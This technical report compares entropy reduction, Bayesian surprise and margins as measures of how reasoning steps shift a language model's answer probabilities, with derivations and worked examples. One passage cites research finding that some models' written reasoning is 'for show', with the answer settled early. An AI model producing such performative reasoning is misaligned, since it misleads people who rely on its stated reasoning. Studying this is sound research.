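# Entropy reduction, Bayesian surprise and margins as measures of belief change in near-certain models

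## How a model's belief is read step by step

Measures of belief change quantify how far a single piece of reasoning or evidence moves a language model's probabilities for the possible answers to a question. They compare the probabilities just before the piece with those just after it. The usual measure is the drop in entropy, which reflects how spread out the probabilities are. The main alternatives are Bayesian surprise and margins. These measures differ most when the model is nearly certain both before and after the piece.

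A *belief* here is a probability distribution over a fixed list of candidate answers, read from a model at one point in its work. The term does not imply anything about what goes on inside the model. A *step* is one piece of reasoning, one tool result or one observation, with a belief read before and after it. The *scorer* is whatever turns the text so far into a belief. It is often the working model itself and sometimes a second model. The *leader* is the answer with the highest probability.

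Medical diagnosis gives an unusually clean example. For *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 cases from published case reports. Each case has ten candidate diagnoses, one correct and nine plausible but wrong, and about 26 observations that arrive one at a time. Because the candidates never change and every observation is a step, a case can yield about 26 directly comparable beliefs.

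A belief in this sense depends on both the model and the text in its context. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models write five separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then sampled several probability estimates after each passage. Roughly half of the variation among the estimates for a case was due to which passage preceded them, so the reasoning text does produce changes in belief that can be tracked.

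### Why anyone tracks beliefs

A chain of thought (the working that a reasoning model writes out before its answer) can be very long, and most of it may not matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied hard mathematics problems whose solutions averaged 144 sentences. They looked for the decisive sentences by measuring how much the distribution of answers shifted at each one.

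*Think or Not?* (2025) tracks the entropy of the answers after each paragraph of reasoning and stops the reasoning once the entropy falls below a threshold. The paper reports that, on the open reasoning model QwQ-32B, this halved the number of tokens (the words and word-pieces that models write) across six benchmarks, while accuracy rose slightly.

Beliefs can also be used to assign credit during training. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as web search, may make dozens of calls before it answers, and a reward for the final answer does not show which calls helped. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the starting model to score how predictable the correct answer has become after each call. The score is a gap d, equal to the average negative log-probability per token of the correct answer plus a small constant. A call that moves the gap from d₁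 to d₂ receives a basic credit of ln(d₁/d₂), so halving the gap gives ln 2 and leaving it unchanged gives zero. Training with credit of this kind on top of the ordinary reward raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 7.2 to 35.6 on a search benchmark called BrowseComp-Plus.

Some of a model's written reasoning may be for show. If the final answer is readable at the outset and never changes, the reasoning that follows probably contributes little to it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found this pattern often when DeepSeek-R1 answered MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly needs recall. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually during the reasoning.

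### Four ways to read a belief

**Forcing an answer.** The most direct method is to interrupt the model's reasoning and make it answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes cutting the reasoning after a given step, appending the marker that ends the model's thinking, adding the opening words of an answer, and letting the model complete it. Repeating this after every step gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model gives before any reasoning.

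Researchers measure a model's belief across possible answers by reading the probabilities it computes for the next token. This is easy with multiple-choice questions. Boppana and colleagues exponentiate the model's raw scores for the letters A to D and divide each result by their total (a softmax), which gives four probabilities that add up to one. Free-form answers take more work. *Think or Not?* grows a tree of possible completions token by token, multiplies the probabilities along each branch, and keeps the five most probable answers on its two mathematics benchmarks. Both methods require token probabilities, which some commercial models do not expose.

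A forced answer measures what the model would answer if it had to stop here.

**Scoring the text of each candidate.** With a list of answers in hand, one can skip the question of what the model would write and compute how probable it finds each answer's exact wording. Feng and colleagues do this in a copy of the conversation, so that the original case carries on undisturbed. They fix the start of the reply up to the point where the diagnosis belongs, compute the log-probability ℓ(y) of each diagnosis y, and normalise over the ten:

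p(y) = exp ℓ(y) / Σ exp ℓ(y′)

This measures the relative probability of ten particular strings, so the result depends on their wording. Each extra token multiplies a string's probability by a factor of at most one, which tends to put long names at a disadvantage. Averaging over tokens, as Tao and colleagues do, can reduce this disadvantage. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) avoids this dependence on wording in a game of guessing an animal from questions and answers. It asks the model separately about each animal, with a yes-or-no question on whether that animal fits everything so far, then normalises the probabilities of "Yes" across the animals to get the belief.

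**Sampling continuations.** The model continues from the same point many times, each time running uninterrupted to a final answer. Its belief is the share of continuations that end in each answer. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) draw 16 continuations at each checkpoint. Bogdan and colleagues draw 100 per sentence.

The result measures which answers the reasoning is likely to reach, averaged over the ways it might continue. Measuring this takes a lot of compute, and with few samples the result is coarse, because sixteen continuations cannot produce any share between zero and one sixteenth. An answer with a true probability of 0.01 will be missing from all sixteen about 85% of the time. Its estimated probability will then be exactly zero, which causes problems for any measure that takes logarithms.

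The last method is to ask the model to state its probabilities. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) uses a prompt that asks for the two best guesses, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. This works on any model, including those that return only text, but the stated probabilities may not match those with which the model actually answers. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared stated and token-based probabilities in a study of simulated consumer choices and found that they produced distinctly different demand curves. It concluded that stated probabilities cannot simply replace token-based ones.

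Smolin and Wilder's results are more favourable to stated probabilities. They gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains (one was screening for kidney disease), and inferred a single underlying number for each case from the responses. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of that number's power to predict the other responses. For weak models it had much less. The two findings are compatible, since a stated probability can rank cases correctly, and so predict decisions well, without matching the token probabilities. But measures of belief change depend on the numerical values, so the disagreement still matters here.

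(There are also methods that look inside. Boppana and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations.)

### An answer now and an answer later

Forcing a model to answer and sampling its continuations can give very different beliefs at the same point in a text. Neither result is a mistake, because forcing measures the answer the model would give now, while sampling measures the answer it would reach if it continued.

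Answers forced partway through a reasoning trace can agree with one another and still be much less accurate than the final answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) forced answers throughout 684 reasoning traces and noted the first point at which those answers agreed. In half of the traces that reached agreement, it came within the first tenth of the text. The agreed answer was correct 27.5% of the time, while the same traces were correct 85.2% of the time when run to completion.

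The effect of reasoning can also be modest. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained to forecast news events. On 67% of the test questions, the answer it was forced to give before any reasoning matched its usual answer after free reasoning. The reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. Presumably a forecaster with a few articles in its prompt has less left to work out than a model halfway through a calculation.

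Forced answers also follow the latest text closely. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested 90 points at which a model already had the correct answer by inserting a sentence that announced an error and gave a wrong answer. Answers forced right after that sentence were correct in 32.2% of cases and repeated the inserted wrong answer in 64.4%. The paper concludes that the right decision at such points is to keep reasoning, so a large change in the forced answer does not establish what the model's final answer would have been.

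The choice of method changes which steps look decisive. When Bogdan and colleagues forced answers, sentences that carry out calculations produced the largest shifts. When they instead sampled whole continuations and compared each sentence with alternatives of a different meaning, planning and backtracking sentences had the largest effects. To see why, suppose an early plan makes a certain calculation almost inevitable, and the answer depends on that calculation. Forced answers stay poor until the calculation appears, so the first method attributes the whole shift to the calculation. Continuations sampled just after the plan already include the calculation, so the second method attributes the shift to the plan.

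### Entropy, divergence and log-odds

The rest of this report uses three quantities, all illustrated with the same example. A question has two possible answers, yes and no, and one step changes the model's belief from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.6).

*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is:

H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

The sum runs over the answers a, and an answer with zero probability contributes nothing. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all the answers are equally likely. For two answers, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. In the example, entropy rises from 0.500 to 0.673 nats because the belief after the step is closer to an even split.

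The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares two beliefs over the same list:

D(new‖old) = Σ new(a) · ln(new(a)/old(a))

The divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability changed, weighted by the new probabilities. In the example, it is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.382 nats. It is zero only when the two beliefs are identical, and it depends on their order, so swapping old and new gives 0.335 nats instead. If the old belief gave an answer a probability of exactly zero and the new one does not, the divergence is infinite. The common remedy is to replace the zero with a small probability, called a *floor*.

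*Log-odds* set one answer against another:

ln(p(a)/p(b))

In the example, the log-odds of yes against no start at ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.386, and end at ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.405. The sign shows which answer is more probable, and zero means a tie. A belief of (0.99, 0.01) gives about 4.595, and the log-odds grow without limit as the smaller probability approaches zero.

### The swap

Sometimes a step changes which answer leads. Boppana and colleagues give an example in which DeepSeek-R1 works on a multiple-choice question about what a line of Python prints. Their probe put about 90% probability on option B, which is correct for Python 2. At step 38 the model began reasoning about Python 3, which the question had specified, and the probe's prediction moved to the correct option. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same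 kind of change with sampled continuations, in which the answer 12 leads at first and 18 then overtakes it. A step is a *pivot* if the leader changes and the new leader holds most of the probability.

A stripped-down pivot will serve as the running example, under the name *the swap*. There are four candidate answers, A, B, C and D, and a single step changes the belief as follows:

| | A | B | C | D |
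|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| After the step | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The model was almost certain of A and is now almost certain of B, while its probabilities for C and D are the same as before. How large is this change in belief?

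## Entropy reduction and the belief changes it cannot register

By the usual measure, the swap is no change at all. *Entropy reduction* is the entropy of a belief before a step minus its entropy afterwards:

ΔH = H(old) − H(new)

A positive value means that the belief became more concentrated. In the swap, entropy is 0.119 nats both before and after the step, so the reduction is 0. If a model instead starts with 25% on each of the four answers and reaches the same final belief in one step, its entropy falls from 1.386 nats to 0.119, a reduction of 1.27. Both models end with 98% on B, but the belief arguably changed more in the swap.

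Entropy does not depend on which answer has which probability, and a near-certain belief has almost no entropy to lose. Both properties contribute to the result of the swap, so they are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

### Entropy reduction as a score for steps

Entropy reduction is attractive because it requires only a list of candidate answers and no answer key. It could therefore help to judge reasoning that is still under way.

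In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) looked for a signal for stopping unproductive reasoning early. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote solutions to nearly 5,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Guo then gave each solution to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, one step at a time. After each step, Guo fed the model the correct answer token by token and averaged the entropy of its predictions at those positions. A step's information gain was the drop in this average since the previous step.

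This entropy fell consistently in solutions that ended correctly. In wrong solutions, it was typically flat or rising in subjects where accuracy was low. In easier subjects, the entropy of wrong solutions often fell too, but it stayed higher than that of correct ones. Guo suggests discarding chains of reasoning whose entropy does not fall. The results are encouraging for whole solutions, but the curves average over many problems, so they do not show that a single step's score is reliable. This version also uses the text of the correct answer, which is not available in real use.

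*Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) proposes the same subtraction as telemetry for monitoring and debugging agents. A test with 72 synthetic runs compared four agent designs. The average gain ranged from 0.218 bits for an agent that answers directly to 0.430 bits for one that plans first (one bit is 0.693 nats). Designs with higher gains also had higher success rates, which ranged from 39% to 78%. Because the runs were synthetic and their beliefs were filled in beforehand, this agreement is a check that the software responds sensibly, but weak evidence about real agents.

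Some papers apply the same subtraction to a different entropy. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) averages the entropy of a model's next-token predictions over each step and compares consecutive steps. This measures how predictable the wording is, and a model can be certain of its answer while still having many ways to phrase the next sentence. On steps that human annotators had marked as correct or wrong, the drop in token entropy detected errors about as well as guessing. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was between 0.49 and 0.53 across five models.

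Whole traces were more informative. Wei and colleagues found that token entropy ended lower in correct traces than in incorrect ones. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) reports a similar pattern on a 2025 mathematics competition, with a smooth late decline in correct traces and a flat, noisy curve in incorrect ones. The entropy of a belief over answers is a different quantity, and these results don't establish how well it would distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones.

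### Permuting the answers leaves entropy unchanged

Entropy is a sum with one term per answer, and each term depends only on that answer's probability. Shuffling the probabilities among the answers only reorders the terms, so an exact swap has an entropy reduction of zero at any level of confidence.

Entropy reduction can miss a belief change even when the model is uncertain and there is plenty of entropy to remove. Suppose a step changes a belief from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The most likely answer becomes the least likely, but entropy is 1.28 nats before and after, so the reduction is zero. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* notes more generally that different sequences of beliefs can have identical entropy curves.

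Entropy does not depend on which answer is correct, so entropy reduction cannot distinguish becoming certain of the truth from becoming certain of a mistake. Going from 25% on each answer to 98% on a wrong one scores 1.27 nats, the same as going to 98% on the correct one. This is a serious problem if the score is a training reward. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, starts from an entropy-based reward and notes that it can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. The reward it uses in training depends on the probability of the correct answer, which is a reasonable fix where an answer key exists.

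Entropy can even fall because evidence has been removed. *SPOT-E* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, and blurs the region of an image to which the answer's entropy is most sensitive. Under heavy blur, entropy can be low because the model relies on its prior expectations, and it can then give a confident wrong answer.

How closely a model's certainty tracks its correctness seems to depend on its training and on the difficulty of the task. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that steps which reduce entropy need not raise the probability of the correct answer, even on average. They also tested sixteen models on four benchmarks and, for each reasoning trace, computed the correlation between the entropy of the answers and −ln of the correct answer's probability. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tends to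 gain probability as the model becomes more certain.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the average correlation for LLaMA-3.1-8B was −0.315 after pretraining alone and 0.755 after instruction tuning. Qwen2.5-14B already had a correlation of 0.783 before any tuning. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.795 on GSM8K but −0.775 on harder algebra problems from MATH, where greater certainty tended to go with a lower probability for the correct answer. Anyone who relies on entropy reduction as a sign of progress should check it on the model and task at hand, because a good result on easy problems may not carry over.

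### A near-certain belief has little entropy to lose

Entropy cannot fall below zero, so a step can reduce it by at most the amount already there. The swap starts with 0.119 nats of entropy, so even a step that made the model completely certain would reduce entropy by only 0.119 nats.

This limit holds for near-certain beliefs in general, and the derivation is short. Suppose that the leader has probability 1−ε and that there are n answers. Imagine drawing an answer from the belief in two stages. The first stage decides whether the answer is the leader. If it is not, which happens with probability ε, the second stage decides which of the other n−1 answers it is. The entropies of the two stages combine as follows:

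H = h(ε) + ε · H(others)

Here h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1−ε) ln(1−ε) is the entropy of a belief with only two answers. H(others) is the entropy among the rivals once their probabilities have been rescaled to add up to one. With n−1 rivals, it can be at most ln(n−1). The total therefore cannot exceed h(ε) + ε ln(n−1), and this limit rises with ε until all n answers are equally likely. So if the leader holds at least 1−δ, with δ no larger than 1−1/n:

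H ≤ h(δ) + δ ln(n−1)

This is a form of Fano's inequality, in which δ is the chance that a best guess is wrong. The inequality is more often used to prove that no method can estimate something accurately from too little information, as Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) states the bound as an exact maximum. A belief reaches it when δ is split equally among the rivals.

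For δ = 0.02 and four answers, the bound is 0.098 + 0.022, or about 0.12 nats. Any two beliefs that meet the condition have entropies between 0 and 0.12 nats, so moving from one to the other changes entropy by at most 0.12 nats. This limit applies to every pivot between such beliefs, whether or not it is an exact swap. The table gives the bound, in nats, for other cases.

| Leader holds at least | 4 answers | 10 answers |
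|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.435 | 0.545 |
| 0.98 | 0.120 | 0.142 |
| 0.99 | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

A longer list of answers helps very little. At 99.9% confidence, entropy can fall by at most about a hundredth of a nat, which could easily be smaller than the noise in the readings.

When a model is already near-certain, it has little entropy left to lose, so strong evidence for the leading answer also scores low. For example, a tool result might be 100 times as probable if A is correct as it is under any other answer. Starting from 25% each, Bayes' rule raises A to about 97%, and entropy falls by 1.22 nats. Starting from the first belief in the swap, the same result raises A from 98% to about 99.98%, and entropy falls by 0.117 nats. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but the second reduction is less than a tenth of the first.

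One response is to leave out cases that were nearly settled from the start. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) does something like this in a benchmark that asks models for informative questions about future events. The benchmark scores a question by how far a prediction market moves when the question's answer becomes known. It drops periods in which the market's price stays within 0.1 of 0 or 1, on the grounds that the event has in effect already been decided. This makes sense for markets, but it is much less appealing for a model that is nearly certain at most steps, because the same filter could remove most of the data, including any pivots.

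### What a higher temperature can fix

Raising the scorer's *temperature* separates the two problems. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Values of T above 1 flatten the belief.

At T = 2, the first belief in the swap becomes roughly (0.804, 0.081, 0.057, 0.057). Its entropy is 0.707 nats, about six times what it was, so a step could now reduce it by much more. But the second belief becomes (0.081, 0.804, 0.057, 0.057), which has the same entropy. The reduction is still zero, as it would be at any temperature, because flattening applies the same operation to every answer's probability.

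Suppose instead that the pivot is not an exact swap and the step ends at (0.005, 0.99, 0.0025, 0.0025), so that the model gives B slightly more probability than it had given A. The entropy reduction is 0.05 nats at the original temperature and 0.13 at T = 2. Both figures would be the same if A had stayed in the lead and risen to 99%, so the change of leader still contributes nothing. The higher temperature only magnifies the gain in confidence.

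### Why good evidence can score below zero

Entropy reduction is negative whenever a belief becomes more spread out. Good evidence often spreads out a confident but mistaken belief, so a negative value does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

Dai and colleagues give the example of an election in which candidate A has a 90% chance of winning until a scandal cuts it to 50%. The scandal is clearly informative, but the entropy reduction is −0.531 bits, or −0.368 nats. Partly for this reason, their benchmark's main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative.

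Entropy reduction can also give opposite credit to two steps that provide equally strong evidence for the same answer. Suppose an agent starts with the first belief in the swap, with A at 98% and B at 1%, and receives two independent observations, each 98 times as probable under B as under A or the other answers. The first observation brings A and B to about 49.7% each, and the second raises B to about 99%. The entropy reductions are −0.61 and +0.67 nats. If B is correct, a reward based on entropy reduction would penalize the agent for the first observation and credit it for the second.

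Arigbabu offers two explanations for a negative reading, that the task was ambiguous or that the agent failed to organise the evidence. Neither fits this example. A third possible explanation is that the agent started out too sure of the wrong answer and the evidence rightly made it less certain.

Part of the confusion arises because the expected entropy reduction cannot be negative for a consistent reasoner, whose belief equals the average of the beliefs that might follow it, weighted by their probabilities. This is because the entropy of that average is never less than the average of the entropies. In the election example, if the only alternative to the scandal was news that made A's victory certain, the scandal must have had a 20% chance for the starting belief to be 90%. The average reduction is then 0.2 × (−0.368) + 0.8 × 0.325, or about 0.19 nats, which is positive even though the reduction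 from the scandal itself is negative.

Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) introduced the classic measure of this kind, which rates a whole experiment rather than a single result. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) likewise distinguishes mutual information, which is an average, from the change between one prior and one posterior. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) overlooks this distinction when it asserts that evidence always reduces the uncertainty in beliefs, and the scandal is a counterexample. A dispute that began in 1996 also concerned whether a single observation can carry a negative amount of information.

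### Settling an open question

Entropy reduction measures how far a step settles a question that was open when the step began. It can detect this even when no single answer is more likely than the rest. If four answers are equally likely and a step rules out two of them, the remaining two are still tied, but entropy has fallen by 0.693 nats. A measure that tracked only the leading answer could miss this progress.

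Entropy reduction suits the search for an object in an unfamiliar house, because at the start the object could be in many places. *Align While Search* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that keeps a belief over possible locations and checks the place with the largest expected entropy reduction. The paper compares it with an agent that uses the same underlying model but was trained on expert demonstrations. In successful searches, the total entropy reduction, which is the first entropy minus the last, was 0.87 for the belief-keeping agent and 0.39 for the other. The comparison is a little uneven, since the second agent kept no explicit belief and the researchers had to infer one from the probabilities of its actions.

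There is better evidence that entropy reduction is useful for choosing actions. When Bae and colleagues made their agent take the action with the second-highest or the lowest expected reduction, its success rate fell. The realised reductions were less orderly, though. In a task that involved putting a mug in a bin, one version of the agent first became less certain as it considered other kinds of location, then quickly settled on the cabinets once the evidence supported them. Scoring each step by entropy reduction would have penalised this early exploration. In 16% of their agent's successful searches, and 41% of the other agent's, the final belief was no more concentrated than the initial one.

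## Bayesian surprise and how it relates to entropy reduction

A search can change an agent's belief a lot while leaving the agent as certain as before. Entropy reduction misses this change because it compares only the entropies of the old and new beliefs. *Bayesian surprise* compares the probabilities that the two beliefs assign to each answer. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(new‖old), which is the sum of new(a) · ln(new(a)/old(a)) over all answers a.

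In the swap, B contributes 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.01), or 4.493 nats, and A contributes 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.98), or −0.046. C and D contribute nothing because their probabilities stay the same. The total surprise is 4.45 nats, while the entropy reduction is zero. Changing (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) also leaves entropy unchanged but gives a surprise of 0.46 nats. This is about a tenth of the surprise from the swap, which seems reasonable because the model never assigned a probability above 0.4.

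### Where the measure comes from

The name comes from research on human vision. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), Itti and Baldi argued that data are surprising to the extent that they change an observer's beliefs, and they chose this divergence to measure the change. They also proposed a unit, the "wow", for a doubling in the probability of a single hypothesis. The swap comes to 6.4 wows. In *Balancing New against Old Information* (2018), Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner also credit a 1995 paper on machine learning by Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber.

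Itti and Baldi tested the idea by tracking the eyes of eight people as they watched video clips. They computed how surprising each part of the picture was at each moment, using simple models of image patches as the hypotheses. Of 10,192 rapid eye movements, 72% went to places more surprising than average, rising to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at at the same time. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best of the six measures they tried. These results are good evidence about attention, but they have little bearing on whether surprise is a good score for reasoning steps.

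### Surprise and surprisal

Bayesian surprise is easily confused with *surprisal*, which information theory defines as −ln of an observation's probability. Surprisal measures how rare the observation is, whereas Bayesian surprise measures how much the observation changes the belief. For example, an observation with a probability of 0.001 under every candidate answer has a surprisal of 6.9 nats but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because it favours no answer over any other.

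Itti and Baldi give the example of a shower of randomly coloured pixels. Every new pattern is extremely improbable, so surprisal stays high, but the patterns soon stop changing what a viewer believes. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* discusses a similar case, a television showing static, as the "snow-screen paradox".

The two quantities are related. By Bayes' rule, an observation o multiplies the probability of answer a by p(o|a)/p(o). Putting this ratio into the definition of surprise gives an equation that *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses in its model of human arousal:

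−ln p(o) = D(new‖old) + Σ new(a) · (−ln p(o|a))

The sum on the right measures how improbable the observation is given each answer, averaged over the answers with the new belief as weights. For text it cannot be negative, so Bayesian surprise never exceeds surprisal. But it can be very large, because the exact wording of a long web page is very improbable whatever the right answer is. A high surprisal is therefore almost no evidence that the page changed the model's belief.

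### What entropy reduction leaves out

Surprise and entropy reduction differ by a single term. To find it, split the logarithm in the definition of surprise:

D(new‖old) = −H(new) + Σ new(a) · (−ln old(a))

Then add H(old), and subtract it again in the form Σ old(a) · (−ln old(a)):

D(new‖old) = [H(old) − H(new)] + Σ (new(a) − old(a)) · (−ln old(a))

The part in square brackets is entropy reduction. We can call the remaining sum the *transfer term*, since it depends on where probability has moved. It multiplies each answer's gain or loss in probability by −ln of that answer's old probability. This weight is only 0.02 for an answer that had 98%, but 4.6 for one that had 1% and 6.9 for one that had 0.1%. The transfer term is therefore large when probability moves to answers that had almost none before.

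In the swap, B gains 0.97 in probability at a weight of 4.605, which adds 4.467 nats. A loses 0.97 at a weight of 0.020, which subtracts 0.020 nats. The transfer term is therefore 4.45 nats and accounts for all of the surprise.

The term is negative when probability moves to answers that were already likely, and entropy reduction is then larger than Bayesian surprise. Surprise is very small when evidence confirms a confident belief.

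### Where the two measures agree

If the old belief is uniform, every answer has the same weight in the transfer term. Gains and losses of probability always add up to zero, so the term is zero and entropy reduction equals Bayesian surprise. For example, both measures are 1.27 nats when the belief goes from 25% on each of four answers to 98% on one, with the remaining 2% divided as in the swap.

*From Hume to Jaynes* treats this special case as a general law. Its mathematical appendix sets the change in entropy equal to −D(new‖old) for every Bayesian update, which would make entropy reduction and surprise equal. The swap is a counterexample, since its entropy reduction is 0 and its surprise is 4.45. The error is easy to overlook in the paper's main example, Laplace's question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, because the equation does hold between Laplace's uniform starting belief and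 any later belief.

The measures also agree on average if the old belief equals the average of the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, as it does for a consistent reasoner. Each answer's gains and losses in probability then cancel across the possible outcomes, so the transfer term averages to zero.

Commenges (2015), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, gives an example of a near-certain belief. A plane has a 0.1% chance of an engine fire. With a fire, it crashes half the time, and without one, it always lands safely. A passenger who knows nothing about the engines should therefore be 99.95% sure of landing safely. The table shows how each piece of news changes that belief, in nats.

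| News | Probability | Entropy reduction | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fire | 0.999 | 0.0043 | 0.0005 |
| Fire | 0.001 | −0.689 | 3.108 |
| Weighted average | | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |

Entropy reduction and Bayesian surprise have exactly the same average, but their scores differ for both pieces of news. Entropy reduction is positive only for the news that nothing is wrong, although a passenger would surely find the news of the fire more informative.

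Commenges shows that average surprise and average entropy reduction both equal the mutual information between the news and the answer. Lindley's 1956 measure is an average of the same kind, and he used it in part to design experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Someone choosing an experiment can use either average, because both give the same ranking.

Search agents are in the same position when they write a query. *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the gain from one search result as its entropy reduction, which can be negative. The agent has to choose its query before it sees the result, so the paper's objective is the expected gain, which equals the expected surprise if the averaging condition holds. A language model's beliefs may not satisfy that condition, and the equality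 doesn't help to score a result that has already arrived.

### Why a pivot cannot hide from surprise

On a single step, surprise can exceed entropy reduction by any amount. If a belief over two answers changes from (1−ε, ε) to (ε, 1−ε), entropy reduction is zero for every ε, while surprise is (1−2ε) · ln((1−ε)/ε). That is 3.7 nats for ε = 0.02, 6.9 for ε = 0.001 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001. Neither surprise nor entropy can be negative, so entropy reduction can exceed surprise by at most the entropy of the old belief, which is very small for a near-certain model.

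The same expression gives a guarantee about pivots. Suppose that the leader has at least 1−δ before the step, that a different leader has at least 1−δ after it, and that δ is below one half. The surprise is then at least

(1−2δ) · ln((1−δ)/δ)

We can prove this by calling the new leader b and merging all the other answers into one. Merging answers never increases a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the surprise is at least as large as the surprise for the two-way belief "b or not b". The probability of b starts at δ or less, because the old leader had at least 1−δ, and ends at 1−δ or more. The two-way surprise grows if b starts lower or ends higher, so it is smallest when b goes from exactly δ to exactly 1−δ. Calculating the surprise for that case gives the formula.

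The next table compares this guarantee with the limit on entropy changes from the previous section. All values are in nats. The entropy column assumes four answers, but the guarantee for surprise holds for any number.

| Both leaders hold at least | Largest possible change in entropy | Smallest possible surprise at a pivot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.435 | 1.76 |
| 0.98 | 0.120 | 3.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.067 | 4.50 |
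| 0.999 | 0.009 | 6.89 |

As a model becomes more confident, a change in its leading answer becomes harder to detect from entropy but produces a larger Bayesian surprise. If the new leading answer started with a probability of exactly zero, however, the surprise value depends on the floor, the small probability substituted for zero.

### No sign and no natural threshold

Bayesian surprise does not distinguish a correction from a mistake. The swap scores 4.45 nats whether B is right or wrong, and a step that undid the swap would score 4.45 again. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Mutual Information Surprise*, calling existing measures of surprise one-sided, whereas people can be surprised in a positive or a negative way. The objection is fair, but giving surprise a sign requires choosing an answer that the belief should move towards or away from, as margin measures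 do.

It is also hard to judge whether a given surprise is large, because the maximum depends on the old belief. A step's surprise is at most −ln of the smallest probability in the old belief, and it reaches that maximum when the step makes the least likely answer certain. The maximum is 1.39 nats for a uniform belief over four answers and 5.30 nats for the first belief in the swap. A surprise of 1.3 nats is therefore close to the maximum in the first case but only about a quarter of it in the second.

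The guarantee for pivots means that flagging all steps above 3.7 nats will catch every pivot between beliefs of at least 98%. Other steps may also exceed this threshold. If B rises from 0.001% to 45% while A falls from almost 100% to 55%, the surprise is 4.49 nats, slightly more than for the swap, even though A still leads. A high surprise is therefore a reason to compare the two beliefs and see whether the leader changed.

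### The order of the two beliefs

An exact swap scores the same in the reverse order, D(old‖new), but most steps do not. For example, when the belief moves from 25% on each answer to the second belief in the swap, D(new‖old) is 1.27 nats and D(old‖new) is 2.42 nats.

Published definitions of Bayesian surprise differ in the order of the two beliefs in the KL divergence. Itti and Baldi put the new belief first, while Faraji and colleagues put the old belief first and also call the result Bayesian surprise. Commenges writes the old belief first but means D(new‖old). Comparing numbers from different papers therefore requires checking their formulas.

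The order of the two beliefs determines which changes produce very large values. D(new‖old) is very large when a step gives substantial probability to an answer that previously had almost none. D(old‖new) is very large when a step nearly rules out an answer that previously had substantial probability, and it is infinite whenever a step rules out a possible answer completely, which is a normal part of reasoning. In the plane example, it is infinite for every flight without a fire, because learning that there is no fire reduces the chance of a crash from 0.05% to zero.

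D(new‖old) seems the better default for scoring steps. It is never infinite for a consistent reasoner, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. Its average also equals the average entropy reduction, which is not true of D(old‖new).

### When a belief hardens

The more data a belief already rests on, the less one more observation can move it, so surprise tends to shrink over time. Itti and Baldi consider this an advantage, since a light that keeps blinking against a still background is surprising only briefly, and people lose interest in it too.

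Wang and colleagues warn that Bayesian surprise can be small even for a discovery like the J particle, which had an unusually long life for its class. After so many observations of shorter-lived particles, a single exception would barely change a Bayesian's beliefs about lifespans. The list of hypotheses is arguably part of the problem. If it had included "this is a new kind of particle", one clear observation might have moved a lot of probability to that hypothesis.

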